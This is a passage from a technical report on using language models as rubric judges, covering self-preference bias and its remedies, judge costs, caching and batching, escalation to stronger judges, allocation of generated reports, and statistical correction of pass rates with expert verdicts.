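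Rewording answers to hide which model wrote them may help less with rubric grading. In Pombal and colleagues' study, judges showed almost no favouritism even towards HealthBench answers they recognised as their own, so rewording those answers would have removed little bias. The judges did favour code they recognised as their own, but rewriting a program without changing what it does is harder than rewriting a memo. Rewording also doesn't stop a judge from accepting a mistake it would have made itself.

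The rewriting model can also introduce errors or repair existing ones. It might round a valuation, drop a qualification or connect two facts that the original report left pages apart, which would earn the generator credit for the rewriting model's work. A cautious procedure would be to:

- use one rewriting model, unrelated to the judge, for every report;
- compare the figures and names before and after with a program;
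- grade criteria about style and length on the original reports;
- have a judge from outside the generators' families grade some reports in both versions, since its verdicts should rarely change.

Rewriting the reports would add only about a tenth to the output tokens if the rewriting model didn't reason first. GPT-5's reports on ProfBench averaged 5,451 characters, or very roughly 1,400 tokens, while GPT-5 used about 14,600 tokens to reason and write each one. The extra checks would probably take more effort than the rewriting.

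### Changing the judge itself

**Activation steering** changes a judge model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text it reads. Researchers compare the activations from cases where the judge unfairly prefers its own answer with those from cases where it judges fairly. They then use the difference to shift the activations away from favouritism each time the judge gives a verdict.

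An earlier paper, *Breaking the Mirror* (Roytburg et al., 2025), reports that steering removed up to 97% of unjustified self-preference. But steering was unreliable when the judge was right to prefer its own answer, which is a serious drawback because strong judges often are right. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so an outside team could try it on gpt-oss-120b but not on GPT-6 or Claude.

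**Recalibration** leaves the judge alone and adjusts its results afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, apply it to Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise or fall after each comparison between two models:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result depends on the two current ratings, and *K* determines how far one comparison can move a rating. With *K* = 32 and two equally rated models, the winner gains 16 points. In UDA, a small neural network sets *K* for each comparison and can lower the winner's result below 1. If it set *K* to 16 and the result to 0.7, the winner would gain only 3.2 points.

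Zhang and colleagues trained a network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of ten judges, using 450,000 comparisons but no human verdicts. The network bases its choice on how similar the two answers being compared are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question. They then tested it on 100 new questions with human ratings.

| Ratings used | Correlation with human ratings |
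|---|---|
| Single judges, uncorrected | 0.65 |
| Single judges, recalibrated | 0.81 |
| Single judges, recalibrated without the judge's own answer | 0.51 |
| Plain average of the ten judges | 0.89 |

Before recalibration, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. But the plain average of the judges' ratings agreed with people better than the recalibrated judges did, so averaging is the better choice for a team that has already paid for ten judges. Recalibration makes more sense when a team trains the network once and then uses a single judge for later comparisons, though that judge must also write its own answer to every question.

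When the network had no information about the judge's own answer, it made the judges agree with one another even more closely but agree with people less than they had before any correction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges prefer long answers, the average will also be skewed toward them. UDA works only on comparisons between two answers, so it would have to be redesigned to correct yes-or-no rubric verdicts.

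### Choosing among the remedies

The choice depends mainly on whether an accurate outsider exists and how many judges the budget allows.

1. **An accurate outsider exists.** Use it for every report. If there is money left, have a second outsider grade some of the tasks, in case the first favours one generator's style.

2. **Every strong judge has a relative on the list, and there is money for three.** Choose accurate judges from three families and ask each for one verdict per criterion, since repeated verdicts from one model tend to repeat its mistakes. Save every verdict separately. Average the judges' scores, leaving out relatives and correcting for leniency, and then calculate the ranking again with the relatives included.

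3. **There is money for only one judge.** Use the most accurate one available and have a judge from another family grade a random sample of tasks for all the generators. Then calculate

   excess = (main judge − second judge, on the main judge's family) − (main judge − second judge, on reports related to neither)

For example, a GPT judge might give OpenAI's reports 68% and xAI's 61%, while a Gemini judge gives the same reports 62% and 59%. The excess is (68 − 62) − (61 − 59) = 4 points. With ten ProfBench tasks and judges that disagree on 20% of verdicts, the standard error would be nearly 4 points, so this result would be inconclusive and only a larger bias would be detectable.

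4. **Two generators change places when a relative's votes are removed.** Report a tie, or ask experts about the criteria on which the judges disagree. The judges' verdicts can't show whether the relative was too generous or the others were too harsh.

Rewriting is worth testing when the only available judge has a large self-enhancement bias. Steering is still mainly a research tool, and splitting an overall mark into criteria is worthwhile for other reasons. Neither removes the need to check a judge against one from another model family.

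## Cutting the cost of the judge

Every judge added to a panel adds to the cost, so the price of a single verdict decides how many checks a team can afford. For a judge that charges by the token, the bill is

cost = verdicts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The token counts are averages per verdict, and the output includes any reasoning the judge does before it answers.

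Wang and colleagues give the cost of each judge for the 3,486 verdicts in ProfBench's public half. GPT-4.1 read 1,619 tokens per verdict and wrote one. At $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, that comes to

3,486 × (1,619 × $2 + 1 × $8) ÷ 1,000,000 = $11.32

The published figure is $11.31, and the one-cent difference presumably comes from rounding in the token counts. Almost all of the cost is for input tokens, since the 3,486 one-word answers cost less than three cents in total.

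Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers. It used 1,779 input tokens and 967 output tokens per verdict. At $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the formula gives exactly the published cost of $41.46, and output accounts for 81% of it. Still, reasoning adds less to the cost than the token counts suggest. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's output from 1 token to 695, but its cost only from $1.87 to $7.92, because the judge has to process the report either way.

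The next table applies the formula to newer judges. The prices and output lengths come from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which ran these models in September and October 2026. The input lengths come from ProfBench and are for older models from the same developers.

| Judge | Input price per million | Output price per million | Output tokens per verdict | Estimated cost on ProfBench |
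|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | 173 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.60 | 852 | $2.60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | 659 | $13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | about 660 | $40 |

These estimates are rough because the judges in that study mostly graded short texts and might reason for longer about a memo. The judges also explained each verdict in a sentence or two. Those explanations made up nearly a quarter of Luna's bill, so a team that never reads them could save that money by leaving them out.

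### How ProfBench reached $0.70

ProfBench's official judge, gpt-oss-120b with mixed reasoning effort, costs $0.70 for the same 3,486 verdicts. That is 1.7% of what Gemini 2.5 Pro costs, and both models get 78.2 on Wang and colleagues' combined score.

Most of the saving comes from cheaper tokens. The judge's bills at low and high effort imply prices of about 7 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, the tokens Gemini used would have cost about $1.45 instead of $41.46. Shorter reasoning accounts for the drop from $1.45 to $0.70. Mixing the effort levels saves even less, since high effort throughout would have cost $0.88.

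Across ProfBench's judges, price is a poor guide to agreement with the experts:

| Judge | Cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.22 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | $0.48 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, mixed effort | $0.70 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | $7.92 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | $11.31 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $41.46 | 79.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | $62.64 | 74.0 |

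Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 285 times as much as Llama 3.3 70B, and its verdicts matched the experts' less often. The half-point difference between the scores of gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Pro is too small to matter, because a score near 79 has a standard error of about 0.7 points with this many verdicts.

A better judge can be worth the money. ProfBench's judges all level off well below the experts, possibly because some criteria depend on things that only the people who wrote them know, and that would hide a real difference in ability between judges. A benchmark with clearer criteria does show a difference. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which has 1,615 verdicts on research reports and 843 on logs of AI agents writing code. The team removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to check. Two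 groups of people then labelled every item separately, and the team settled their disagreements. The judges' scores are balanced accuracies.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

On research reports, gpt-oss-120b is 5.8 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap is widest on criteria about logic, where gpt-oss-120b scores 84.6 and Gemini 95.7. If a 5.8-point gap in accuracy held over 3,486 verdicts, the better judge would avoid about 200 errors for about $39 more, or about 20 cents per error. The extra cost is probably worthwhile for a bank choosing a model for its memos, but a developer who needs millions of verdicts to train a model may not be able to afford it.

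The choice of judge also depends on what the scores are for. When Rao and Callison-Burch graded commercial research tools with Autorubric, Gemini 3 Flash cost five to six times less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two judges agreed on the ranking but not on the scores, so Gemini 3 Flash is good value for ranking tools but a poor substitute when the scores themselves are needed.

### The comparison with PaperBench

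Wang and colleagues compare their $0.70 with the $1,320 spent on PaperBench's test of its judge, almost 1,900 times as much. PaperBench's submissions are code repositories, so a judge has much more to read for each criterion than in a report of a few pages.

The cost of using a conventional judge on ProfBench helps separate the effect of the material from the effect of the judge. Grading ProfBench with Gemini 2.5 Pro costs 1/32 as much as grading PaperBench, and switching to gpt-oss-120b cuts the cost by another factor of 59. If o4-mini at high effort is a fairer equivalent of PaperBench's judge, the material accounts for a factor of about 120 and the change of judge for about 16, because o4-mini costs $10.93 on ProfBench.

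Wang and colleagues' method therefore accounts for a 16- to 59-fold difference in cost, and mostly consists of choosing a model with cheap tokens. PaperBench's users could make the same switch, but RuVerBench suggests they would lose more grading quality, since gpt-oss-120b scores 12 points below the best judge on coding logs.

### Paying less to read the same report

ProfBench sends the judge the same report about 29 times, once for each criterion. *Prompt caching* makes this cheaper. The provider temporarily stores its processing of the start of a prompt, and charges less when another request begins with exactly the same text. For GPT-5.6 Luna, cached input costs $0.02 per million tokens instead of $0.20.

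The cache can reuse only the opening of a prompt, so the order of the prompt matters. ProfBench's prompt starts with the report, so all calls about that report share almost the whole prompt. Autorubric puts the criterion before the text being graded. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent Luna 5,003 criteria one at a time, 80% of the input tokens came from the cache, but nearly all of these were Autorubric's own long instructions. OpenAI charged more than the full rate for the graded text, because it bills $0.25 per million for tokens it writes to the cache, even if they are never reused.

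If 1,550 of the 1,619 tokens in a ProfBench prompt were the same for every criterion on a report, caching them would cut Luna's input cost from $1.13 to about 21 cents and the whole bill from about $1.85 to $0.94. Caching would not reduce the 72 cents that Luna's reasoning and explanations cost. Wang and colleagues say that caching can reduce a bill to a tenth, which is possible only if input makes up nearly all of the bill.

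Caching doesn't always reduce the cost. Calls sent at once may miss the cache because the provider has not stored the prompt's opening yet, so it is safer to wait for the first call on a report to finish before sending the rest. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported no cached tokens in Rao and Callison-Burch's runs.

### Several criteria in one call

*Batching* also avoids resending the report, by asking for several verdicts in one call. Unlike caching, it changes the judge's task, so it can change the verdicts.

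Peng and colleagues tested it with six judges on a fifth of RuVerBench. The table shows how each judge's score on research reports changed compared with grading one criterion per call.

| Criteria per call | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5-27B | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −2.6 | +0.3 | −3.7 | −1.7 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Three | −6.5 | −5.4 | −3.6 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −4.9 |
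| Four | −1.9 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −1.1 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

The average loss was about one point for batches of two or four and about three and a half for batches of three. There is no obvious reason for three to be worse than four, so some of the difference must be noise, which is unsurprising with only about 320 verdicts. Batching seems likely to cause a small loss for most judges.

Grading several criteria per call reduced accuracy much more on coding logs than on reports. With five criteria per call, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points of balanced accuracy and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4. These figures are very rough, because the sample contained only about 30 failed criteria and balanced accuracy gives those failures half the weight. But every judge was less accurate with four or five criteria per call. The logs average 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for the reports, and the evidence for one criterion may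 be spread across dozens of steps.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, put the whole rubric in one call when grading answers to medical and scientific questions. Accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two judges, Qwen2.5 3B, became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. The larger one, gpt-oss-20b, changed much less. Three other models supplied the reference verdicts, including a larger model from the same family as gpt-oss-20b, so the comparison between the judges is weaker than it would be if experts had supplied them. The position effect doesn't depend on the reference verdicts, because it is measured only by how often the same judge's verdict was yes in each format. Putting the critical criteria at the top of a rubric would place them where a weak judge is most lenient.

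Stronger judges may lose no accuracy when they read the whole rubric at once. Rao and Callison-Burch had Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade nine sets of material both ways. On the two sets with only yes-or-no criteria, student chemistry answers and HealthBench replies, reading the whole rubric at once changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On the other seven, which mostly use rating scales, there were two clear gains and two clear losses.

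None of these tests is close to ProfBench's 29 criteria for a report of several pages. The chemistry answers had about seven criteria each and the HealthBench replies about two. Dev and colleagues' small biology test comes nearest, with lists of up to 22 items.

### Why batching saves so little

Grading one criterion at a time took Rao and Callison-Burch 4.9 times as many calls as grading whole rubrics, but with Luna it cost only 1.82 times as much.

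| GPT-5.6 Luna | One criterion per call | Whole rubric per call |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 5,003 | 1,021 |
| Input tokens | 12.1 million | 3.9 million |
| Output tokens | 0.87 million | 0.57 million |
| Input cost | $0.80 | $0.33 |
| Output cost | $1.04 | $0.69 |
| Total | $1.84 | $1.01 |
| Total without caching | $3.45 | $1.46 |

The main reason is that batching removed only about a third of Luna's output, which was already the larger part of the bill. Luna has to generate reasoning for every criterion and an explanation for every verdict in either format. Input fell by two thirds instead of four fifths, because a call with the whole rubric has a longer prompt. Caching had also made the repeated instructions cheap. Without caching, the ratio would have been 2.36.

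Gemini's ratio was only 1.79 even though it had no cached tokens, which confirms that caching is not the main explanation. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.23 based on the actual bills, but the service that routed the requests used different providers in the two runs. At DeepSeek's list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

Batching all of a report's criteria into one call saves far more when the judge answers in one word, because there is almost no output to pay for. On ProfBench, it would cut GPT-4.1's cost from $11.31 to about $1. It would cut Luna's estimated cost from $1.85 to about 56 cents, if Luna's output fell by a third as it did in Rao and Callison-Burch's test. Caching alone cuts Luna's cost to 94 cents without changing the judge's task, so batching would save only another 38 cents.

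For a reasoning judge on professional reports, the better default is therefore to send one criterion per call, with the report at the start of the prompt. Batching the criteria makes more sense with a judge that answers in one word or a provider without caching, once batching has been tested against some expert verdicts. The order of the criteria in a batch should vary between reports so that the same criterion doesn't always benefit from coming early. A failed batch call also loses more verdicts. Five of DeepSeek's whole-rubric calls failed and lost 24 verdicts, whereas nine failed single-criterion calls lost nine.

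### Judges built only to give verdicts

Since output is so expensive, some companies have built *decision models*, which take a text and a list of questions and return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. These are the probability-only models that Lukassen and colleagues tested for bias. Rao and Callison-Burch compare two of them, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, with the three LLM judges. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and Decider costs $0.02. Output is free for both.

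| Judge | Accuracy, chemistry answers | Accuracy, HealthBench replies | Cost for all nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% | $0.06 |
| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% | $0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% | $1.84 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% | $4.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% | $20.59 |

Jev also finished in 29 seconds, while Luna took more than 14 minutes. In 27 comparisons with the LLM judges, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four. Three of its four wins were on the yes-or-no material, which is encouraging for rubrics like ProfBench's.

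At these prices, grading ProfBench would cost less than two cents. But no decision model in this study was tested on anything like an investment memo. The longest text in the seven rating-scale sets had 1,114 words, and the LLM judges were among their developers' cheaper models. A decision model also gives no reason for its verdict, so an expert checking a surprising one has to search the report without help.

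A decision model doesn't write reports, but it may still be related to models that do. Perplexity built Decider from Qwen3.8-27B, and its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of the examples. Anyone using Decider to compare GPT or Qwen models with others should test it for bias, as they would any other judge.

### Wrong in the same places

A cheap judge that works differently from an LLM can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven rating-scale sets, 84 in all, and checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on them. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

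Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence that a verdict is right when the judges tend to make the same errors. Suppose each judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no criteria. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the criteria, and 94% of those shared verdicts are right. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's errors, they agree on 80% of the criteria, but only 87.5% of those shared verdicts are right.

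Peng and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They report that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlap by only 16.1% on average on research reports, and conclude that strong judges are not interchangeable. But these judges make few errors, so even a small overlap can be more than chance. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with these error rates would overlap by about 4%, a quarter of the reported figure. A second strong judge can still catch most of the first one's mistakes on research reports, though fewer than if their errors were independent. It will probably help least with the mistakes that the first judge makes most confidently.

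Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on those the raters disagreed about. When every judge confidently contradicts an expert, it is worth asking whoever wrote the criterion whether its wording matches what they meant.

Asking the same judge again is an even weaker check. On RuVerBench's research reports, taking the majority of three votes tripled the price and changed scores by −0.2 to +0.9 points. On the coding logs, gpt-oss-120b was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria. Repeated voting lowered its accuracy on those criteria from 10.5% with a single vote to zero with a majority of nine.

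### Sending only the doubtful cases to a better judge

In *escalation*, a cheap judge gives every verdict along with a measure of its confidence, and a more expensive judge replaces the verdicts whose confidence falls below a threshold. If gpt-oss-120b grades all of ProfBench and passes 20% of the verdicts to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cost is

$0.70 + 0.20 × $41.46 = $8.99

This is 78% less than using Gemini for everything. The true cost would probably be somewhat higher, because doubtful cases are likely to need longer reasoning than average.

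*Trust or Escalate* (Jaehun Jung and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee about how often the accepted verdicts agree with people's. The user sets a target, such as agreement on 90% of the verdicts that the system accepts, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 5%. The system then uses a set of human verdicts to determine how confident a judge must be for its answer to be accepted. ProfBench, which Jung also worked on, cites the method as an inspiration for its judge, but that judge's effort depends on the field and type of criterion, and it has no measure of confidence.

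The threshold needs a safety margin because a judge could do well on the human-graded sample by luck. Suppose a judge meets a proposed threshold on 200 of the sample verdicts. If its true rate of agreement with people were only 90%, it would typically disagree with them on about 20 of those verdicts, and on 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. Allowing at most 12 disagreements, or 94% agreement in the sample, keeps the risk of accepting a threshold with only 90% true agreement below 5%. Trying many thresholds and picking the best would invalidate this calculation, so the procedure tests them in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first failure.

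The guarantee has conditions that matter for professional reports:

- The human-graded sample must resemble the later work. A new generator with a different style, or a new type of task, requires a new sample.
- The verdicts should be independent. Verdicts on the same memo tend to go wrong together, so 200 verdicts from seven memos provide much less evidence than 200 from separate memos.
- The promise covers the average of the accepted verdicts. It could hold overall while the judge does badly in finance.
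- If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a person has to decide or the criterion goes ungraded.

The last condition could apply often on ProfBench, where no judge has a macro-F1 above 73.4 in finance. A 90% target might therefore leave many finance criteria without a verdict.

Escalation also depends on identifying which of the cheap judge's verdicts are likely to be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found Jev's confidence only moderately useful for this. On six of the rating-scale sets, a correct verdict had higher confidence than an incorrect one between 57% and 70% of the time. On the seventh, a set of learners' essays, confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing the two.

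They then calculated what would have happened if Jev had passed its doubtful verdicts to one of the three LLM judges. On seven of the nine sets, this escalation would have matched the most accurate LLM judge at less than half its cost. But it would have improved on the best single judge by at most 2.0 points, even with the threshold chosen on the same data. Escalation can beat the expensive judge only by keeping verdicts that the cheap judge gets right and the expensive one gets wrong, and there are few of these because the judges make many of the same errors.

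Batching criteria removes much of the saving from escalation, because if the expensive judge grades whole rubrics, one doubtful criterion is enough to send it the entire text. On one set of dialogue replies, Jev's grades were uncertain for 38% of the criteria, but 82% of the replies had at least one such criterion. On the chemistry answers, batching raised the cost of matching the best judge from 7% of that judge's price to 57%. An expensive judge used for escalation should therefore grade one criterion at a time.

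The extra $8.29 in the ProfBench example would probably buy very little. Replacing all of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts with Gemini 2.5 Pro's raises macro-F1 by only half a point, so replacing a fifth of them can help much more only if Gemini is right on exactly the cases where gpt-oss-120b is unsure. Before paying for escalation, a team can have both judges grade a few dozen doubtful criteria that experts have already marked. If the expensive judge does no better on those, the doubtful cases should go to the person who wrote the criteria.

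## Deciding how many reports to generate and how many verdicts to buy from experts

When a verdict costs a fiftieth of a cent, writing the reports costs far more than judging them. Wang and colleagues had each model write 16 reports on each of ProfBench's 40 public tasks, or 640 in all. OpenAI's o3 read an average of 18,445 tokens and wrote 4,709 for each report. At $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, that comes to

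640 × (18,445 × $2 + 4,709 × $8) ÷ 1,000,000 = $47.72

Judging the 640 reports cost about $3.50, only 7% of the total. The proportion depends on the generator:

| Generator | Cost of 640 reports |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | $1.35 |
| o3 | $47.72 |
| GPT-5, high effort | $112.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | $164.39 |
| o3 with web search instead of source documents | $340.68 |

When gpt-oss-120b generates the reports, judging them costs more than twice as much as writing them. With web search, o3 read about 242,000 tokens per report, and the search fees would add about $6 more.

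### What experts cost

Human experts cost far more than either. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times on 220 tasks and had three people grade each sample. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours at roughly an hour each, though ranking several models' work in one sitting would reduce the total. ProfBench's 80 tasks took their authors 10 to 20 hours each, or 800 to 1,600 hours in total, not counting the reviewers' time.

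Published figures on expert pay are scarce. Wang and colleagues say only that their experts often earned more per hour than full-time staff in the same fields. The clearest figures, from Dev and colleagues, are for non-experts. Three administrative assistants, paid $60 an hour, each took about five hours to grade 47 school essays, at a cost of $300 per person. GPT-4.1 graded the same number for 19 cents. Crowdworkers would have cost about $80 for the same five hours.

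Hiring cheaper people doesn't easily solve the problem, because GPT-4.1's grades were also about 3 percentage points closer to the experts' grades than the assistants' grades were. On a set of biology answers, though, the difference between GPT-4.1 and non-experts was too small to be clear.

Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and gives 20 verdicts an hour. Each verdict then costs $5, about 25,000 times as much as one from ProfBench's judge, and grading a report on 29 criteria costs $145. The assumed speed is plausible, because the 92 verdicts on a typical ProfBench task would then take under five of the 10 to 20 hours its author spends on it.

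Even a team with enough money may not be able to get the same experts again. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts graded models on executives' decision tasks, notes that a new group of graders would produce different numbers. As the original experts become unavailable, adding a newer model therefore eventually means repeating the whole study.

### How many reports to generate for each task

A model writes a different report each time, and its scores vary much more on some tasks than on others. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 16 reports on one ProfBench chemistry task scored from 11.2 to 63.8, while its reports on another scored from 82.0 to 96.1. A single report gives a fair idea of the model's ability on the second task but very little idea of it on the first, so it makes sense to generate more reports for the first.

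Wang and colleagues treat this as a problem of minimising variance. Let *v*ᵢ be the variance of a model's scores on task *i*, and *n*ᵢ the number of reports it writes for that task. The overall score averages the *N* task averages, so its variance is

(1/*N*²) × (*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂ + … + *v*ₙ/*n*ₙ)

The aim is to make the sum in brackets as small as possible with a fixed total of *B* reports.

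One more report on task *i* reduces its term by roughly *v*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ². If this saving were larger for one task than for another, moving a report to that task would reduce the total. At the best split, the savings must therefore be equal:

*v*₁/*n*₁² = *v*₂/*n*₂²

Taking square roots gives *σ*₁/*n*₁ = *σ*₂/*n*₂, where *σ* is the standard deviation. The ideal number of reports is therefore proportional to the standard deviation of the task's scores:

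*n*ᵢ = *B* × *σ*ᵢ ÷ (sum of all the *σ*s)

Suppose we divide ten reports between two tasks with standard deviations of 20 and 5. The variances are 400 and 25, and the rule gives eight reports to the first task and two to the second.

| Split | Sum to minimise |
|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 400/8 + 25/2 = 62.5 |
| 5 and 5 | 400/5 + 25/5 = 85 |
| 9 and 1 | 400/9 + 25/1 = 69.4 |

An even split would need about 14 reports to match the 8–2 split. The program must average each task's reports before it averages the tasks, because pooling all ten reports would make the first task count four times as much as the second.

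Wang and colleagues use a search algorithm to find the best allocation, because the numbers must be whole and every task needs at least one report. They estimated the variances from 16 reports per task by each of four models, then cut the total from 640 reports to 160, an average of four per task. This reduces the cost of o3's reports from $48 to $12.

Wang and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the cut does not compromise robustness. The standard deviation of the overall score with 160 reports is half of what it would be with one report per task. But averaging four independent reports for every task would also halve it, so the figure doesn't show how much the allocation contributed. They did find the allocation better than an even split at every budget they tried. However, they tested it on the same four models that supplied the variances, and a new model's scores might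 vary most on different tasks.

For o3, the overall score had a standard deviation of 1.3 points from one set of 40 reports to the next. The standard error is about 0.3 points with 16 reports per task and at most about 0.65 with four, so the smaller run is roughly half as precise. Saving $36 is probably worth that loss of precision, unless two models score within a point or two of each other.

More reports per task cannot make up for having few tasks. Suppose a model's true scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the 40 tasks are a sample from a much larger set. The standard error is about 3.4 points with one report per task, and 3.2 with four or 16. A bank that wants to know how a model will do on next year's memos should therefore add tasks before it adds reports, though each new task needs its own rubric. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some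 of this error, because a hard task lowers both scores.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

An LLM judge can grade thousands of criteria in the time an expert takes to grade a few dozen. Experts can grade just a small sample, and evaluators can then use those verdicts to correct the judge's overall pass rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual formula for this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

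The formula uses *sensitivity*, which is 1 minus the judge's false-fail rate, and *specificity*, which is 1 minus its false-pass rate. It reverses the earlier calculation of the share of criteria that a judge with known error rates will pass:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge passes 60% of a model's criteria, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the estimate is

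(0.60 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.70 = 0.57

Now suppose the judge is more lenient with its own family, so that its specificity on those reports is only 0.70. The same observed 60% becomes

(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50

The judge gives both models 60%, but their true scores are seven points apart. The correction recovers this gap only if experts have graded reports by a model from the judge's own family. A team that measured the judge's error rates on unrelated models and applied them to both would correct both scores to 57% and still report a tie.

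Reusing the judge's error rates removes the need for expert verdicts on a new model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid even if the expert-graded sample contains a different proportion of good answers, provided those rates are the same.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption. The study used a model to classify pairs of points from different reviewers as similar or dissimilar. The model classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones correctly, and the study applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. Such a small sample makes the corrected rate imprecise when similar pairs are rare. If the model labelled 5% of pairs similar, the formula would give a true rate of about 2%. But three errors in 94 are consistent with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%, so the true rate could be close to zero.

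### When shared error rates reverse a result

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested reuse on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known. Two judges graded answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead when Mistral Large was the judge.

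| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the rates. Using separate rates for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

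The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Qwen ahead, even though it is related to Gemma 3, so favouritism doesn't explain this case. A judge's error rates can differ between models for other reasons too, and testing for self-enhancement bias alone won't show whether it is safe to use the same error rates across models.

Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model and checking whether they differ. This check would have given a clear warning in biology. In maths, the difference between the models' rates was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points when the two models were almost exactly tied. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an alternative that builds the error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs. Experts would still have to supply evidence about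 each group.

### How many expert verdicts the correction needs

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. With *n* verdicts from the judge, and expert verdicts on *m*₀ failed criteria and *m*₁ satisfied ones, it is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *p* is the observed pass rate, *θ* the true rate, *q*₀ the specificity and *q*₁ the sensitivity. More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term. The other two depend on the experts.

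In one of their examples, about 200 expert verdicts are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but that number is a poor guide to ProfBench. The example judge has a specificity of 0.70 and passes 30% of answers, so all of its passes could be mistakes and the estimated true pass rate is zero. About half of the interval would fall below zero, and the method cuts off that half. If the true pass rate were 50%, an interval that narrow would take about 640 expert verdicts with the same judge, but only about 385 if the experts' verdicts were averaged and the judge ignored.

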